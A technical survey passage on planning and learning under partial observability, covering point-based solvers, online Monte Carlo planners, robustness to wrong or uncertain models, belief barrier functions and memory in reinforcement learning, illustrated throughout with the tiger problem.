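In the tiger problem, an agent that starts at p = 0.5 and follows the optimal policy holds only five beliefs: 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97. A planner that found the best plans for those five would lose nothing by ignoring the rest. Point-based value iteration (PBVI), which Pineau and colleagues first published in 2003, relies on this idea and keeps a finite set B of beliefs, with at most one α-vector for each.

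For each belief in the set B, point-based value iteration (PBVI) considers every action. For each observation that could follow an action, it picks the existing vector that is best for that observation. It adds these vectors to the immediate reward, then keeps the resulting vector for the best action. The exact method tries every combination of follow-up plans, whereas PBVI picks the best follow-up for each observation separately, which takes polynomial time. Because each vector gives a plan's value in every state, the vectors can also be used to estimate values at beliefs outside B. PBVI then adds more beliefs to B, roughly doubling the set each time, and repeats.

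If the initial values are low enough, PBVI never overestimates. Every vector represents something the agent could actually do, so leaving out a vector can only lower the estimate. Pineau and colleagues also proved that the error is at most

(Rmax − Rmin) δ / (1 − γ)²

where Rmax and Rmin are the largest and smallest rewards in a single step, and δ is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest one in B, adding up the differences in all the probabilities. The error therefore goes to zero as the points fill the space. In practice the bound can be far too loose to use. With 101 evenly spaced beliefs in the tiger problem and a discount factor of 0.95, δ is 0.01 and the bound is 440, for a value of 19.4. PBVI with only the five beliefs listed above gets that value exactly.

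The choice of belief points matters more than their number. Random points work reasonably well in problems with fewer than about 20 states, but they can't cover the space when there are a hundred or more. Pineau and colleagues got better results by simulating the agent from beliefs already in the set and adding beliefs far from the existing ones. This let them handle problems with about a thousand states, including one in which a robot searches for a missing person.

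*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) narrows the search further. It aims to sample only the beliefs that the agent can reach under an optimal policy, rather than all those it can reach under some sequence of actions. In the tiger problem, the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs, because it could keep listening and build up any lead, but an optimal policy reaches only the five above. The optimal policy is unknown at the start, so SARSOP estimates which beliefs it would reach and revises that estimate as it runs. It maintains a lower bound on the value from α-vectors, and an upper bound that it can initialize with the fully observed solution, as in QMDP. From the starting belief, it follows the action with the highest upper bound and the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds. It updates the values along this path and discards beliefs that an optimal policy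 is unlikely to visit.

The gap at the starting belief directly measures how far the current policy could be from optimal, which PBVI's theorem does not do. A user can stop the solver at any time and have both a policy and this measurement. In simulated navigation, grasping and target-tracking tasks, SARSOP was substantially faster than one of the best earlier solvers on most problems, and solvers of this type could handle up to about 100,000 states in reasonable time. Kurniawati and colleagues also mention a competing solver that uses the fully observed solution to choose which beliefs to explore. It does well on some problems but gets worse when the agent needs a long series of information-gathering actions, as QMDP's failure would suggest.

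*What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* (Hsu, Lee and Rong, 2007) examines why these methods work so well on a problem that is so hard in theory. If a small number of balls of a given radius can cover every belief reachable from the start, a planner can find a good approximation quickly. If only the beliefs reachable under an optimal policy can be covered this way, the problem is still NP-hard in general, but it becomes easy again if the planner is given the centres of the balls. So most of the difficulty lies in finding the relevant beliefs, and SARSOP finds them with a heuristic that is not guaranteed to be fast.

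α-vectors also require a finite list of states. For continuous states, Kara and Yüksel, in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review continuity conditions under which an optimal policy exists and under which a finite model approximates the problem well.

### Planning only for the current belief

PBVI and SARSOP compute a policy before the agent starts. Other solvers plan at each step of the task, for the current belief only. Two well-known examples use random simulation, so they don't have to calculate with a probability for every state.

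David Silver and Joel Veness published POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) in 2010. It represents the belief by a collection of sampled states, called particles. To choose an action, it picks a particle at random, simulates a sequence of actions and observations from there, records the total reward, and repeats this thousands of times. The results accumulate in a tree whose branches are histories. At each history in the tree, the simulation tries the action with the highest score

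average reward so far + c √(ln N / n)

where N counts the visits to that history, n counts the times the simulation tried that action there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions with few trials, so the search doesn't abandon an action after one unlucky result. When the agent has acted and received a real observation, it keeps the simulated states that produced the same observation as its new particles.

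POMCP needs only a simulator, not the probability tables T and O. Silver and Veness used it on a partially observable version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, too many to list in an α-vector. Its value estimates are guaranteed to converge to the optimal values only as the number of simulations goes to infinity, and only if the particles represent the true belief. After any realistic number of simulations, the agent has no bound on its error. The search can take extraordinarily long to find a good plan that begins with unpromising steps, as plans to gather information often do. The particles can also run out if the agent receives an observation that few or none of the simulations produced.

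DESPOT, by Nan Ye, Adhiraj Somani, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee, keeps a stronger guarantee by fixing the randomness in advance. It draws K scenarios, each with a starting state and a stream of random numbers that determines every later chance event, so a given sequence of actions always has the same outcome within a scenario. It then searches for the policy that does best on average over the K scenarios. With 3 actions and 100 possible observations, a full tree has 300⁵ branches after five steps, or about 2.4 trillion, while a tree for 500 scenarios has at most 3⁵ × 500, or 121,500.

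A policy can overfit the sampled scenarios. DESPOT therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to a policy's size from the policy's estimated value. If the search runs to completion, the policy it finds is, with high probability, nearly as good as any policy with few branches. This guarantee is weak for tasks where every good policy is large.

The number of scenarios matters most when rare events carry large penalties. In the tiger problem, if the planner holds a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is behind one door, the tiger is behind that door in all ten sampled scenarios about one time in five. The planner would then treat the other door as safe and open it, for an average reward of −6.5. A few hundred scenarios make this error negligible here, but a disaster with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from a set of 500 scenarios about 60 per cent of the time.

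### Keeping the whole distribution of returns

All these solvers maximize the average reward, and an average can hide rare disasters even when the planner computes it exactly. The optimal tiger policy opens the tiger's door about once in every 33 openings. Someone who couldn't survive the encounter would want a larger lead before opening a door, but an α-vector contains only average returns, not the risk.

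*Reinforcement Learning under State and Outcome Uncertainty* (Preuett, Zhang and Ahmad, 2026) replaces each number in the α-vector with a probability distribution over returns and calls the result a ψ-vector. To evaluate a plan at belief b, the planner mixes each state's distribution in proportion to b(s). The paper's algorithm, distributional point-based value iteration (DPBVI), otherwise follows PBVI. It stores each distribution as a histogram with 51 possible returns, so in theory an update takes about 51 times as much computation.

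DPBVI still chooses the plan with the highest mean, so it should find the same policy as PBVI, and the experiments only check that it does. In a problem with two states and a sensor that is right 60 per cent of the time, both algorithms took 789 iterations, PBVI in 0.08 seconds and DPBVI in 0.40. In a stricter test on the same problem, their values always differed by less than 0.03 per cent. The other problem, a small grid with a locked door, took 0.014 seconds with PBVI and 55 seconds with DPBVI. It had a perfect sensor and a known starting state, so it didn't test partial observability.

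Preuett and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the correct distribution of returns for a fixed policy, but their proof for the optimal policy assumes that one action is strictly better than the others at every belief. The value of each action changes continuously with the belief, so two actions must tie wherever the best action changes. The assumption can therefore hold only if the same action is best at every belief, in which case the agent has no use for observations. It fails even in the tiger problem. At a tie, two plans can have the same mean return but quite different distributions, and the algorithm may keep switching between them.

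Preuett and colleagues present the method as groundwork for planners that limit risk, which they leave to later work. A new rule for choosing among finished ψ-vectors won't be enough to build one, because PBVI and DPBVI both pick the best continuation separately after each observation. This works for means, because a plan's mean is the weighted average of its branches' means. It doesn't work in general for a criterion such as the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, where the best choice after one observation can depend on how much risk the plan carries after the others.

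## Acting on a belief computed from the wrong model, 2007 to 2026

Bayes' rule gives the exact belief only if the model's probabilities are right. In the tiger problem, where an agent can pay 1 point to listen before it opens one of two doors, suppose that listening is 70 per cent accurate but the model puts it at 85 per cent. After two reports that agree, the agent's belief is 0.97, as before, but the true probability is only

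0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

The agent opens the other door expecting to gain 6.7 points on average, and it actually loses about 7.

Overrating the sensor costs more than underrating it. The best policy for an 85 per cent sensor waits until one side is two reports ahead. For a 70 per cent sensor, the best policy waits for a lead of five. The average rewards per step, over a long run without discounting, are:

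| Policy | Sensor is 70% accurate | Sensor is 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a lead of two | −2.36 | 1.08 |
| Wait for a lead of five | −0.28 | 0.35 |

An agent that overrates its sensor loses 2.08 points per step compared with the best policy, and one that underrates it loses 0.73.

The error can be detected from the reports but not from the agent's belief. Under the agent's model, two reports about the same tiger should disagree 25.5 per cent of the time, but with the worse sensor they disagree 42 per cent of the time. A few hundred reports would be enough to reveal the difference. The agent doesn't check how often reports disagree, because its model treats the sensor's accuracy as known.

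### When a filter forgets its mistakes

The mildest error is a wrong starting belief, or prior, in an otherwise correct model. Suppose one agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left and another starts with 0.9. Both hear the same reports from a sensor that is right 85 per cent of the time. After two more reports for the right than for the left, their probabilities for the left are 0.03 and 0.22. After four more, they are 0.001 and 0.009.

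A filter is stable if beliefs that start from different priors merge in this way as observations come in. *Stochastic Observability and Filter Stability under Several Criteria*, also titled *Converse Results on Filter Stability Criteria and Stochastic Non-Linear Observability* (2018), shows that sufficiently informative observations make the filters' one-step predictions merge. Random dynamics can also make beliefs merge. When the agent opens a door and the tiger moves to a random side, the old belief no longer matters. Because the prior's influence fades, some policies do well with only a short window of recent observations. If the tiger never moved and the sensor were useless, the two agents' beliefs would never merge. A prior of exactly zero is also permanent, because Bayes' rule can't raise it.

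A wrong prior has a limited effect on cost even without stability. The expected cost of any fixed policy is an average over starting states, weighted by the prior, so a small change in the prior changes the cost only slightly. *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control* (2018) treats this case in detail. Wrong dynamics are harder to handle because they affect every later step.

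### When a small model error has a small cost

Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control*, asked what happens when a designer computes the optimal policy for slightly wrong dynamics and applies it to the real system. They assumed that the designer knows the sensor model and the prior. If the cost of a step is never negative and never exceeds c, the policy's excess cost is at most

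2c · γ / (1 − γ)² · d

where γ is the discount factor. To get d, take the modelled and true distributions of the next state, add up the absolute differences between their probabilities, and use the largest total over all states and actions. This is the total variation distance. The proof shows that after k steps, the probabilities of whole histories under the two models differ by at most kd, whatever the policy. Discounting and adding up the k's gives γ/(1 − γ)².

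The bound goes to zero as the model error does, but it is loose. If γ is 0.95 and the model shifts one percentage point of probability from one next state to another, then d is 0.02 and the bound is 15.2c, although no policy's total cost can exceed 20c.

Total variation is also a strict measure of error in a continuous system. If a noise-free model predicts that a cart will stop a millimetre from where it really stops, the two distributions don't overlap, and d reaches its maximum of 2. Weak convergence requires only that the average of every bounded continuous function approach its true value, so a prediction does converge if its distance from the true position shrinks to zero. Kara and Yüksel point out that models learned from data typically converge in this weaker sense.

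Their counterexample shows that weak convergence isn't enough by itself. The state x lies between −1 and 1, the sensor is useless, and each step costs (x − u)², so the agent's action u is a guess at the state. The true state starts at 1 and jumps to 1 or −1 with equal probability at every step. From anywhere other than 1 or −1, it would go to 0 and stay there. The model is the same except that jumps from 1 and −1 land 1/n short, at 1 − 1/n or −1 + 1/n, so the modelled state goes to 0 on the next step.

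With n = 1,000, the model's prediction of the next state is off by only 0.001. With γ = 0.95, it predicts a total cost of about 0.95, but the true cost is 19. The agent still guesses correctly in this example because 0 is the best guess after the first step under both models. But if it could avoid the task by accepting a cost of 5 at the start, an agent using the wrong model would go ahead with the task and incur the cost of 19.

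The trouble comes from dynamics that treat a state of exactly 1 differently from a state of 0.999. Kara and Yüksel prove that the excess cost does go to zero under weak convergence if the following hold:

- The true dynamics and the models change gradually with the state and action, and the models still converge when the state and action vary slightly along the way.
- The cost is bounded and continuous, and the set of actions is closed and bounded.
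- The distribution of sensor readings changes gradually with the state, as measured by total variation.

The last condition holds when the sensor reading has smooth random noise, but fails when the sensor reads a continuous state perfectly. A little sensor noise therefore makes the theorem easier to apply. The corresponding theorem for fully observed systems needs an extra condition on the optimal policies.

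These results do not directly cover the tiger example, where the error is in the sensor model. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) studies changes in both the dynamics and the sensor, and notes that earlier work usually varied only one of them. Long-run average costs also need separate treatment because they do not discount errors far in the future. *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control* (2020) shows that the conditions for discounted costs may not suffice for average costs.

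### How errors build up in the filter

An agent that updates its belief with a learned model adds a new error at every update, and Bayes' rule can amplify the earlier errors. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) gives a condition under which the total error stays bounded.

Their condition uses two measures of overlap. Take any two states and the same action, and add up the probability that their next-state distributions have in common. The smallest such overlap is κ_P. The smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states is κ_O. Both are 0 if some pair of distributions has nothing in common, and 1 if all are identical. The condition is that

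α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_O)

be less than 1. The expected error in the belief after t steps, measured as the largest error in the probability of any event, is then at most

(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α) · B [δ_O + (3 − 2κ_O) δ_P / 2]

δ_O and δ_P are the errors in the learned sensor and dynamics parameters, respectively, and B limits how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. The part after the dot is the error that one update adds. The fraction before the dot accounts for accumulation over time and never exceeds 1/(1 − α).

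The tiger problem doesn't meet the condition. The tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, so κ_P is 0. With a sensor that is right 85 per cent of the time, κ_O is 0.3 and α is 3.1. To bring α below 1, the probability that the tiger switches doors between reports would have to be between 34 and 66 per cent. At 40 per cent, α is 0.62 and accumulated errors are at most 2.6 times the error from one update, but a report is then nearly worthless by the time the agent acts on it. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic systems. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter that fails it may still work well.

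The theorem also compares two filters that receive the same recorded actions and observations, so it can't rule out the kind of feedback between estimate and action that made Doyle's LQG counterexample unstable. But Zolnouri and Cayci's own application uses recorded data. They estimate a reward function from people's preferences between past interactions, where the hidden state might be what a user intended. More preference data would reduce the statistical error in the estimated reward, but not the part of their bound that comes from the wrong model.

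### Planning against a set of models

If the designer can't find the right model, the alternative is to plan for all the plausible ones. In 2007 Hideaki Itoh and Kiyohiko Nakamura let a POMDP's probabilities lie anywhere in given intervals, but they accepted a policy if it was best for some choice of values within them. A robust POMDP asks for more. It seeks the policy that achieves

max over policies π of min over models M of E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ]

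where rₜ is the reward at step t. As in H∞ control, one can read this as a game, here against an opponent whom the literature calls nature.

Takayuki Osogami's *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (2015) proved that the worst-case value is still convex in the belief, so value iteration still works. The paper also gave a point-based version of value iteration. Later methods limited the size of the policy instead. In *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, Murat Cubuktepe and colleagues computed controllers with a fixed amount of memory for large problems in aircraft collision avoidance and for a spacecraft.

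Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* that these methods don't all solve the same problem. One difference is whether the true model is fixed once or can change at every step. In their example, a delivery drone's probability of drifting is unknown but fixed if the cause is a dented blade, and keeps changing if the cause is wind.

In a fully observed problem where the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest, it makes no difference whether nature chooses once or at every step. The agent needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice. Under partial observability, the agent acts differently in the same state depending on its history, and nature can exploit that. In one small problem that Bovy and colleagues constructed, the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ if nature chooses once and 65½ if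 it chooses at every step.

What nature sees can matter far more. In another of their examples, nature sets a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, where high values favour one action and low values favour the other. The agent gets 30 if nature sees its action first, because nature then always picks a value that is bad for that action. If nature has to set the probability first, the agent can choose at random between the two actions and get 150. The agent's information also matters. *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (2019) assumes that the agent can observe nature's earlier choices, which most other work does not.

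Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier methods. In four of them, including Osogami's, nature chooses the model at every step after seeing the action, while in the other two, including Cubuktepe and colleagues', the model is fixed in advance. One of the four papers defined its problem with a single fixed model but solved the version in which nature keeps changing it. Its guarantee still holds because the algorithm planned for a stronger opponent, but the policy may be more cautious than the problem requires.

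Bovy and colleagues also proved that every robust POMDP of their kind is equivalent to a two-player game with partial observations, and that an optimal policy exists for any finite number of steps. They left the discounted infinite-horizon case open. In *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs*, Krale, Bovy and colleagues (2025) explain that even evaluating a finished policy is difficult, because it requires finding nature's best response, itself a hard planning problem.

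### Training one controller for a hundred thousand models

Checking a policy is easier if the true model is fixed and comes from a finite list. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, call such a list a hidden-model POMDP. The models share their states, actions and observations but can differ in dynamics and rewards.

In their introductory example, a robot must get past a rock that could be in one of three places. The robot can't observe its own position, only whether the rock is in its current row, and wind sometimes pushes it south. A controller optimized for one rock position hits the rock at least once on average when the rock is in some other position. A controller with just two memory nodes can identify the rock's position and go around it, with at most a 2 per cent chance of a collision for any of the three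 positions.

Their algorithm, RFPG, finds such controllers by alternating two steps:

1. It finds the model in which the current controller does worst. It doesn't test the models one by one. Many models agree on what a given action does in a given state, so RFPG merges those cases and passes the compressed problem to a verification tool called PAYNT.
2. It improves the controller on that worst model with ten steps of gradient ascent, adjusting both how the controller acts and what it remembers. Then it searches for the worst model again.

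Improving the controller on one model can make it worse on another, so progress isn't steady. RFPG therefore returns the best controller it found before time ran out. This may not be the best possible controller, but its worst-case value is known, which gives a guarantee for every model on the list.

Galesloot and colleagues tested RFPG on six problems with between 81 and about 131,000 models. The competing methods couldn't handle the full lists, so they trained on ten randomly chosen models, with an hour for each run. One set of results, for a problem with about 12,000 possible arrangements of obstacles, was:

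| Method | Worst value on the ten models | Worst value on all models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve each of the ten, keep the most robust controller | −180 | −284 |
| Gradient ascent on a random mixture of the ten | −173 | −230 |
| RFPG trained on the ten | −149 | −220 |
| RFPG trained on all models | not reported | −206 |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because RFPG had the same ten models as its competitors. Searching for the worst model still helped, and access to the full list of models helped further. On the problem with 131,000 models, the best competitor reached 64 per cent of RFPG's value.

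Some competitors did better than RFPG, by 7 per cent on a problem with 140 models and by 10 per cent on one with 1,600. On the larger problem, RFPG did 23 per cent better when it trained on ten models than on all of them. Its advantage was clear on the three largest lists of models, where a random sample of ten is likely to miss the difficult cases. All the tests were simulations with discrete states. In a Robohub post, *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), Galesloot says that real deployment will have to handle continuous states.

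### Are worst-case policies too cautious?

A policy chosen for the worst model can do badly under the likely one. If the designer of the tiger agent knows only that the sensor's accuracy is between 70 and 85 per cent, the worst case is 70, and the robust choice is to wait for a lead of five. If the accuracy is really 85 per cent, this policy loses two thirds of the available reward. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes that optimising for either the worst case or the average over models can produce a policy far below the optimum under some model.

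Much of this caution comes from the set of models, and a designer can often choose a better set, for example by narrowing it as data come in. If a thousand pairs of reports disagree about as often as expected from a sensor that is 85 per cent accurate, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 83 to 87 per cent. The robust policy then waits for a lead of three, and at 85 per cent accuracy it loses 0.10 points per step instead of 0.73.

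Many methods choose the worst probabilities in the uncertainty set for each state independently, but in practice one cause, such as a worn part, often affects many states in related ways. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) builds these relations into the set for fully observed problems. Its policies did better than those computed with each state treated independently, both in the worst case and under the nominal model. Galesloot and colleagues similarly argue for fixing the model at the start, calling it "overly conservative" to let the environment change completely at each step.

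If the model stays fixed, the agent can also learn it. A tiger agent that counted disagreements could discover that its sensor is 85 per cent accurate and switch to waiting for a lead of two. The max-min objective doesn't reward this, because over a long run the agent has the same worst case, −0.28, as one that always waits for a lead of five. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* uses a criterion that would distinguish the two agents, because it limits the loss relative to the optimum in every model.

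### How much sensor error a policy can take

A smaller set makes the policy less cautious but is more likely to leave out the true model. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) compute how far the sensor's probabilities can move before a finished policy's value might fall below a minimum acceptable level, so they don't have to choose a set in advance. The result is similar to a gain margin. For the tiger policy that waits for a lead of two, the average reward stays positive as long as the sensor is more than about 79 per cent accurate, so a sensor modelled at 85 per cent has a margin of about 6 percentage points.

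The worst-case value can only fall as the allowed error grows, so their algorithm can find the margin by repeatedly halving an interval and solving a worst-case problem each time. A sensor error that can change with the history is a stronger opponent than a fixed one, but its worst case is easier to compute. The calculation only has to track the controller's memory node and takes polynomial time, while the calculation for a fixed error can take exponential time. The method handled problems with tens of thousands of states. One motivating case is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose policy comes from QMDP and an approximate sensor model.

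### Barrier functions on beliefs

When the main requirement is to avoid an accident, control engineers often handle safety separately with a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In discrete time, a typical rule allows an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state)

for some η between 0 and 1. The system can then approach the boundary, but if it starts on the safe side it never crosses. At each step, the controller picks the allowed action closest to the one it would otherwise have taken.

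When the agent can't see the state, h has to depend on the belief. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) combine belief barrier functions with one component that gathers information and another that heads for the goal. They bound the probability of an accident over a limited time using conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into a limit on the next one. With 99 past errors, for example, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the next error will be no larger than the 95th smallest, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

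Vahs and colleagues report that the controller solves only a small quadratic optimization problem at each step, which it can do in real time even when more than 10,000 numbers describe the belief. In simulation and on a space-robotics platform, it was safer and completed more tasks than leading POMDP solvers with safety constraints.

A barrier function doesn't correct the belief it depends on. If a rule let the tiger agent open a door only when it was at least 95 per cent sure of avoiding the tiger, the agent could open a door when it was 97 per cent sure, even though the true probability was 84 per cent. Conformal prediction can catch such an error if the past data come from the real sensor, but not if they come from a simulator built with the same wrong sensor accuracy.

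## Reinforcement learning from observations instead of states, 1994 to 2026

Computing a belief requires a model, and most reinforcement-learning agents start without one. The simplest way to train such an agent is to use an algorithm built for MDPs, with the observation in place of the state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed that this can perform very badly even when only two states produce the same observation.

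### Two states that look the same

In their example, the agent has two actions, A and B, and gets the same observation in both states. A is right in one state and B in the other. The right action earns R and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action loses R and leaves the agent where it is.

A memoryless policy that always picks the same action is right at most once, because being right moves the agent to the state where that action is wrong, and there it stays. Picking at random breaks even. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B. If its first choice is wrong, it stays in the same state, so its second choice is right, and so is every choice after that. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the expected totals are:

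| Policy | First action right | First action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | −8 | −10 |
| A or B at random | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate A and B | 10 | 8 |

An agent that could see the state would always get 10. The losses grow in proportion to R, so confusing two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm for MDPs, estimates an action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step. Singh and colleagues proved that if the agent explores with a fixed random policy, the estimates still converge when the algorithm gets observations instead of states, but the values they converge to depend on that policy. If the agent picks A 90 per cent of the time while learning, it spends 90 per cent of its time in the state where A is wrong, so A loses 0.8 on average and B gains 0.8. Q-learning then values B at 8 and A at 6.4.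 An agent that acts on these values always picks B, and its actual total discounted reward is at most −8.

The trouble arises partly because Q-learning values an action by the observation that comes next. In another of their examples, two different observations both lead to a third, and a payoff of 2 always follows by one route and never by the other. An algorithm that looks only one step ahead gives both routes the same value, because the next observation is the same. This is less of a problem for algorithms that credit an action with rewards from several later steps. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, one of them, sarsa(λ), often does very well with memoryless policies where Q-learning does poorly. But finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, and in the two-state problem even the best one earns no net reward.

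### Stacked frames and recurrent networks

The simplest kind of memory is a window of recent observations that the algorithm treats as the state. One screen of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, while two consecutive screens show both. The deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari games using the last four screens as its state. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, found no game among the 49 in DQN's original test that was still partially observable with four screens.

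A window of recent observations doesn't help if the agent needs an older one. Tao and colleagues recommend a T-shaped maze as a first test of any memory method. A signal at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the far end. If the corridor is ten steps long, an agent that keeps only its last four observations has lost the signal by the time it reaches the turn. A longer window would fix this, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length. With 100 possible observations, there are 100 million windows of four and 10²⁰ of ten.

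A recurrent network instead carries a list of numbers from step to step and updates it with each observation. A Kalman filter does the same with x̂, but training determines what a recurrent network's numbers represent, and they need not represent a belief. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of DQN with a recurrent LSTM layer of the same size and gave the network one frame at a time. To make Pong partially observable, they blanked each screen with probability one half. An agent needs at least two visible screens to work out the ball's velocity. A window of four screens has fewer than two visible about 31 per cent of the time, and a window of ten about 1 per cent.

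The recurrent network learned to play this flickering Pong well from single frames, though a DQN that saw the last ten frames was also a viable option. On nine ordinary Atari games, the recurrent network did about as well as DQN on average. It scored higher on Frostbite (2,875 to 519) and lower on Beam Rider (3,269 to 6,923). Hausknecht and Stone also trained both networks on normal screens and then tested them on flickering ones. Both did much worse, but the recurrent network kept a larger share of its original score, which was its clearest advantage over DQN.

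### World models

An agent can also learn a model and use it somewhat as a planner would. Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, describe a widely used design, the recurrent state-space model. It has a hidden state s that is random, so the model can represent uncertainty, and it trains four parts together:

- A transition model predicts the distribution of the next s from the last s and the action.
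- A representation model does the same but also uses the new observation.
- An observation model reconstructs the image from s.
- A reward model predicts the reward from s.

The first two parts correspond to the prediction and correction steps of a Kalman filter, but the dynamics need not be linear. Training pulls their distributions together, so the prediction made without the image comes close to the estimate made with it. To choose an action, the agent can sample many action sequences, simulate each with the transition and reward models, and then sample more sequences near the best ones.

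Planning uses only the transition model, since future images aren't available. Islam and Huber point out that many common benchmarks are nearly fully observable, so the model can infer the state s from the current image and may never learn to predict well. They hide a random part of each image during training, half of it on average, and show the whole image at test time. This improved planning on three of four simulated control tasks but made almost no difference on the fourth, a cart and pole, perhaps because the pole already swings out of view.

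An agent may not need a model at all. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Tianwei Ni and colleagues compared a carefully tuned recurrent agent, which learns no model, with six specialised methods on the benchmarks from those methods' papers. The recurrent agent matched or beat them on 18 of 21 tasks. One of the six was a model-based method for robots with hidden positions or velocities, and the recurrent agent beat it on six of eight tasks.

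Earlier papers had often reported poor results for recurrent agents, and Ni and colleagues attribute this to how researchers built the agents. Reinforcement learning algorithms often train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. When the two shared one recurrent memory, the agent failed to learn either of two simple test problems, probably because the critic's errors dominated the training of the memory. Changing the underlying learning algorithm multiplied the score on one task by 6.8. The best length of history for training varied by task. Cutting it from 64 steps to 5 more than doubled the score on one task, while lengthening it to 400 helped on another. The recurrent agent took 17.5 times as long as one specialised method for the same number of simulated steps.

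### Measuring what memory contributes

On a task with hidden friction and density, Ni and colleagues' recurrent agent did better than an "oracle" that received the hidden values. They explain that they had tuned the settings for the recurrent agent and reused them for the oracle. In Tao and colleagues' tests on simulated robots with hidden velocities, recurrent agents also often outscored memoryless agents that had the full state. If an agent with less information can score higher, its score isn't a good measure of how well it recovers the missing information.

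Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues argued in *POPGym* (2023) that reinforcement-learning benchmarks still largely ignored partial observability. They released 15 partially observable environments and 13 memory models to test on them. POBAX, a later benchmark by Tao and colleagues, adds a requirement called memory improvability, meaning that an agent with more state information must do clearly better than one with less when everything else is about equal. The difference in their performance measures how much an agent could gain from memory.

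In the game Battleship, a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. In the POBAX version, the player observes only whether the last shot hit. A player that could see the ships would score far higher than any player relying on memory, so a fairer upper end for the range is the score of a player with a complete record of past shots.

Tao and colleagues tested two recurrent methods and a transformer, which looks back over a fixed stretch of history, on games, mazes and robots controlled from images. All three did better than agents given only the current observation and worse than agents given more state information. None of the three could learn the hardest maze, which the researchers left out as an unsolved challenge. That maze also has rare rewards and is hard to explore, so memory may not be the only cause of the failure.

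A network's memory might store evidence without recording how reliable it is. Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, tested whether giving the agent a separate estimate of its uncertainty would help. In each episode the agent has to guess a hidden sign, plus or minus, from noisy readings. It can guess at any time, for a gain or loss of 1, or pay 0.05 to wait for another reading. The noise level is also hidden and varies between episodes. Xiao trained the agents on one range of noise levels and then tested them on a higher range they had never met:

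| Agent | Return, familiar noise | Return, unseen higher noise |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 | 0.630 |
| Plain recurrent summary | 0.924 | 0.643 |
| Summary with explicit uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.650 |

The advantage of 0.007 under unseen noise is smaller than the spread between training runs, and there were only three runs, so the experiment hardly separates the two recurrent agents. Some of the drop under higher noise is unavoidable because each reading carries less information, but the agent's stated uncertainty was also wrong. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 2.5 percentage points to 16, almost the same as for the plain recurrent agent. Training the agent to match the correct belief for the familiar noise lowered its score under unseen noise to 0.634. Like the tiger agent that overrates its sensor, it had learned a belief calculation that was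 wrong for the new noise levels.

### Physical parameters as hidden state

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) argue in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that almost all real systems are partially observable. A robot has no sensor for the wear in its joints, and a recommender system can't measure a user's state of mind. Hidden variables like these often make a system's dynamics appear to change over time or differ at random from one machine to the next. The difference between a simulator and a real robot can also be treated as an effect of hidden variables.

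In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a policy entirely in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm. They randomized 95 parameters, drawing new values for properties such as the masses of the arm's parts and the puck's friction at the start of each episode, and varying the sensor noise and the delay between actions at every step. The policy was trained to maximize its average reward over these variations of the simulator, but it never received the parameters. They are a hidden state that it can infer only from how the arm and puck respond.

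Suppose that a unit of push moves the puck either one centimetre or two, depending on friction, and the target is 10 centimetres away. A memoryless policy observes the remaining distance but not the friction. If it pushes in proportion to that distance, the safest choice is two thirds of a unit per centimetre, which leaves the puck either short of the target or past it by a third of the distance after each push. A policy with memory can make the same first push, compare how far the puck moved with how hard it pushed, and reach the target exactly with the second push.

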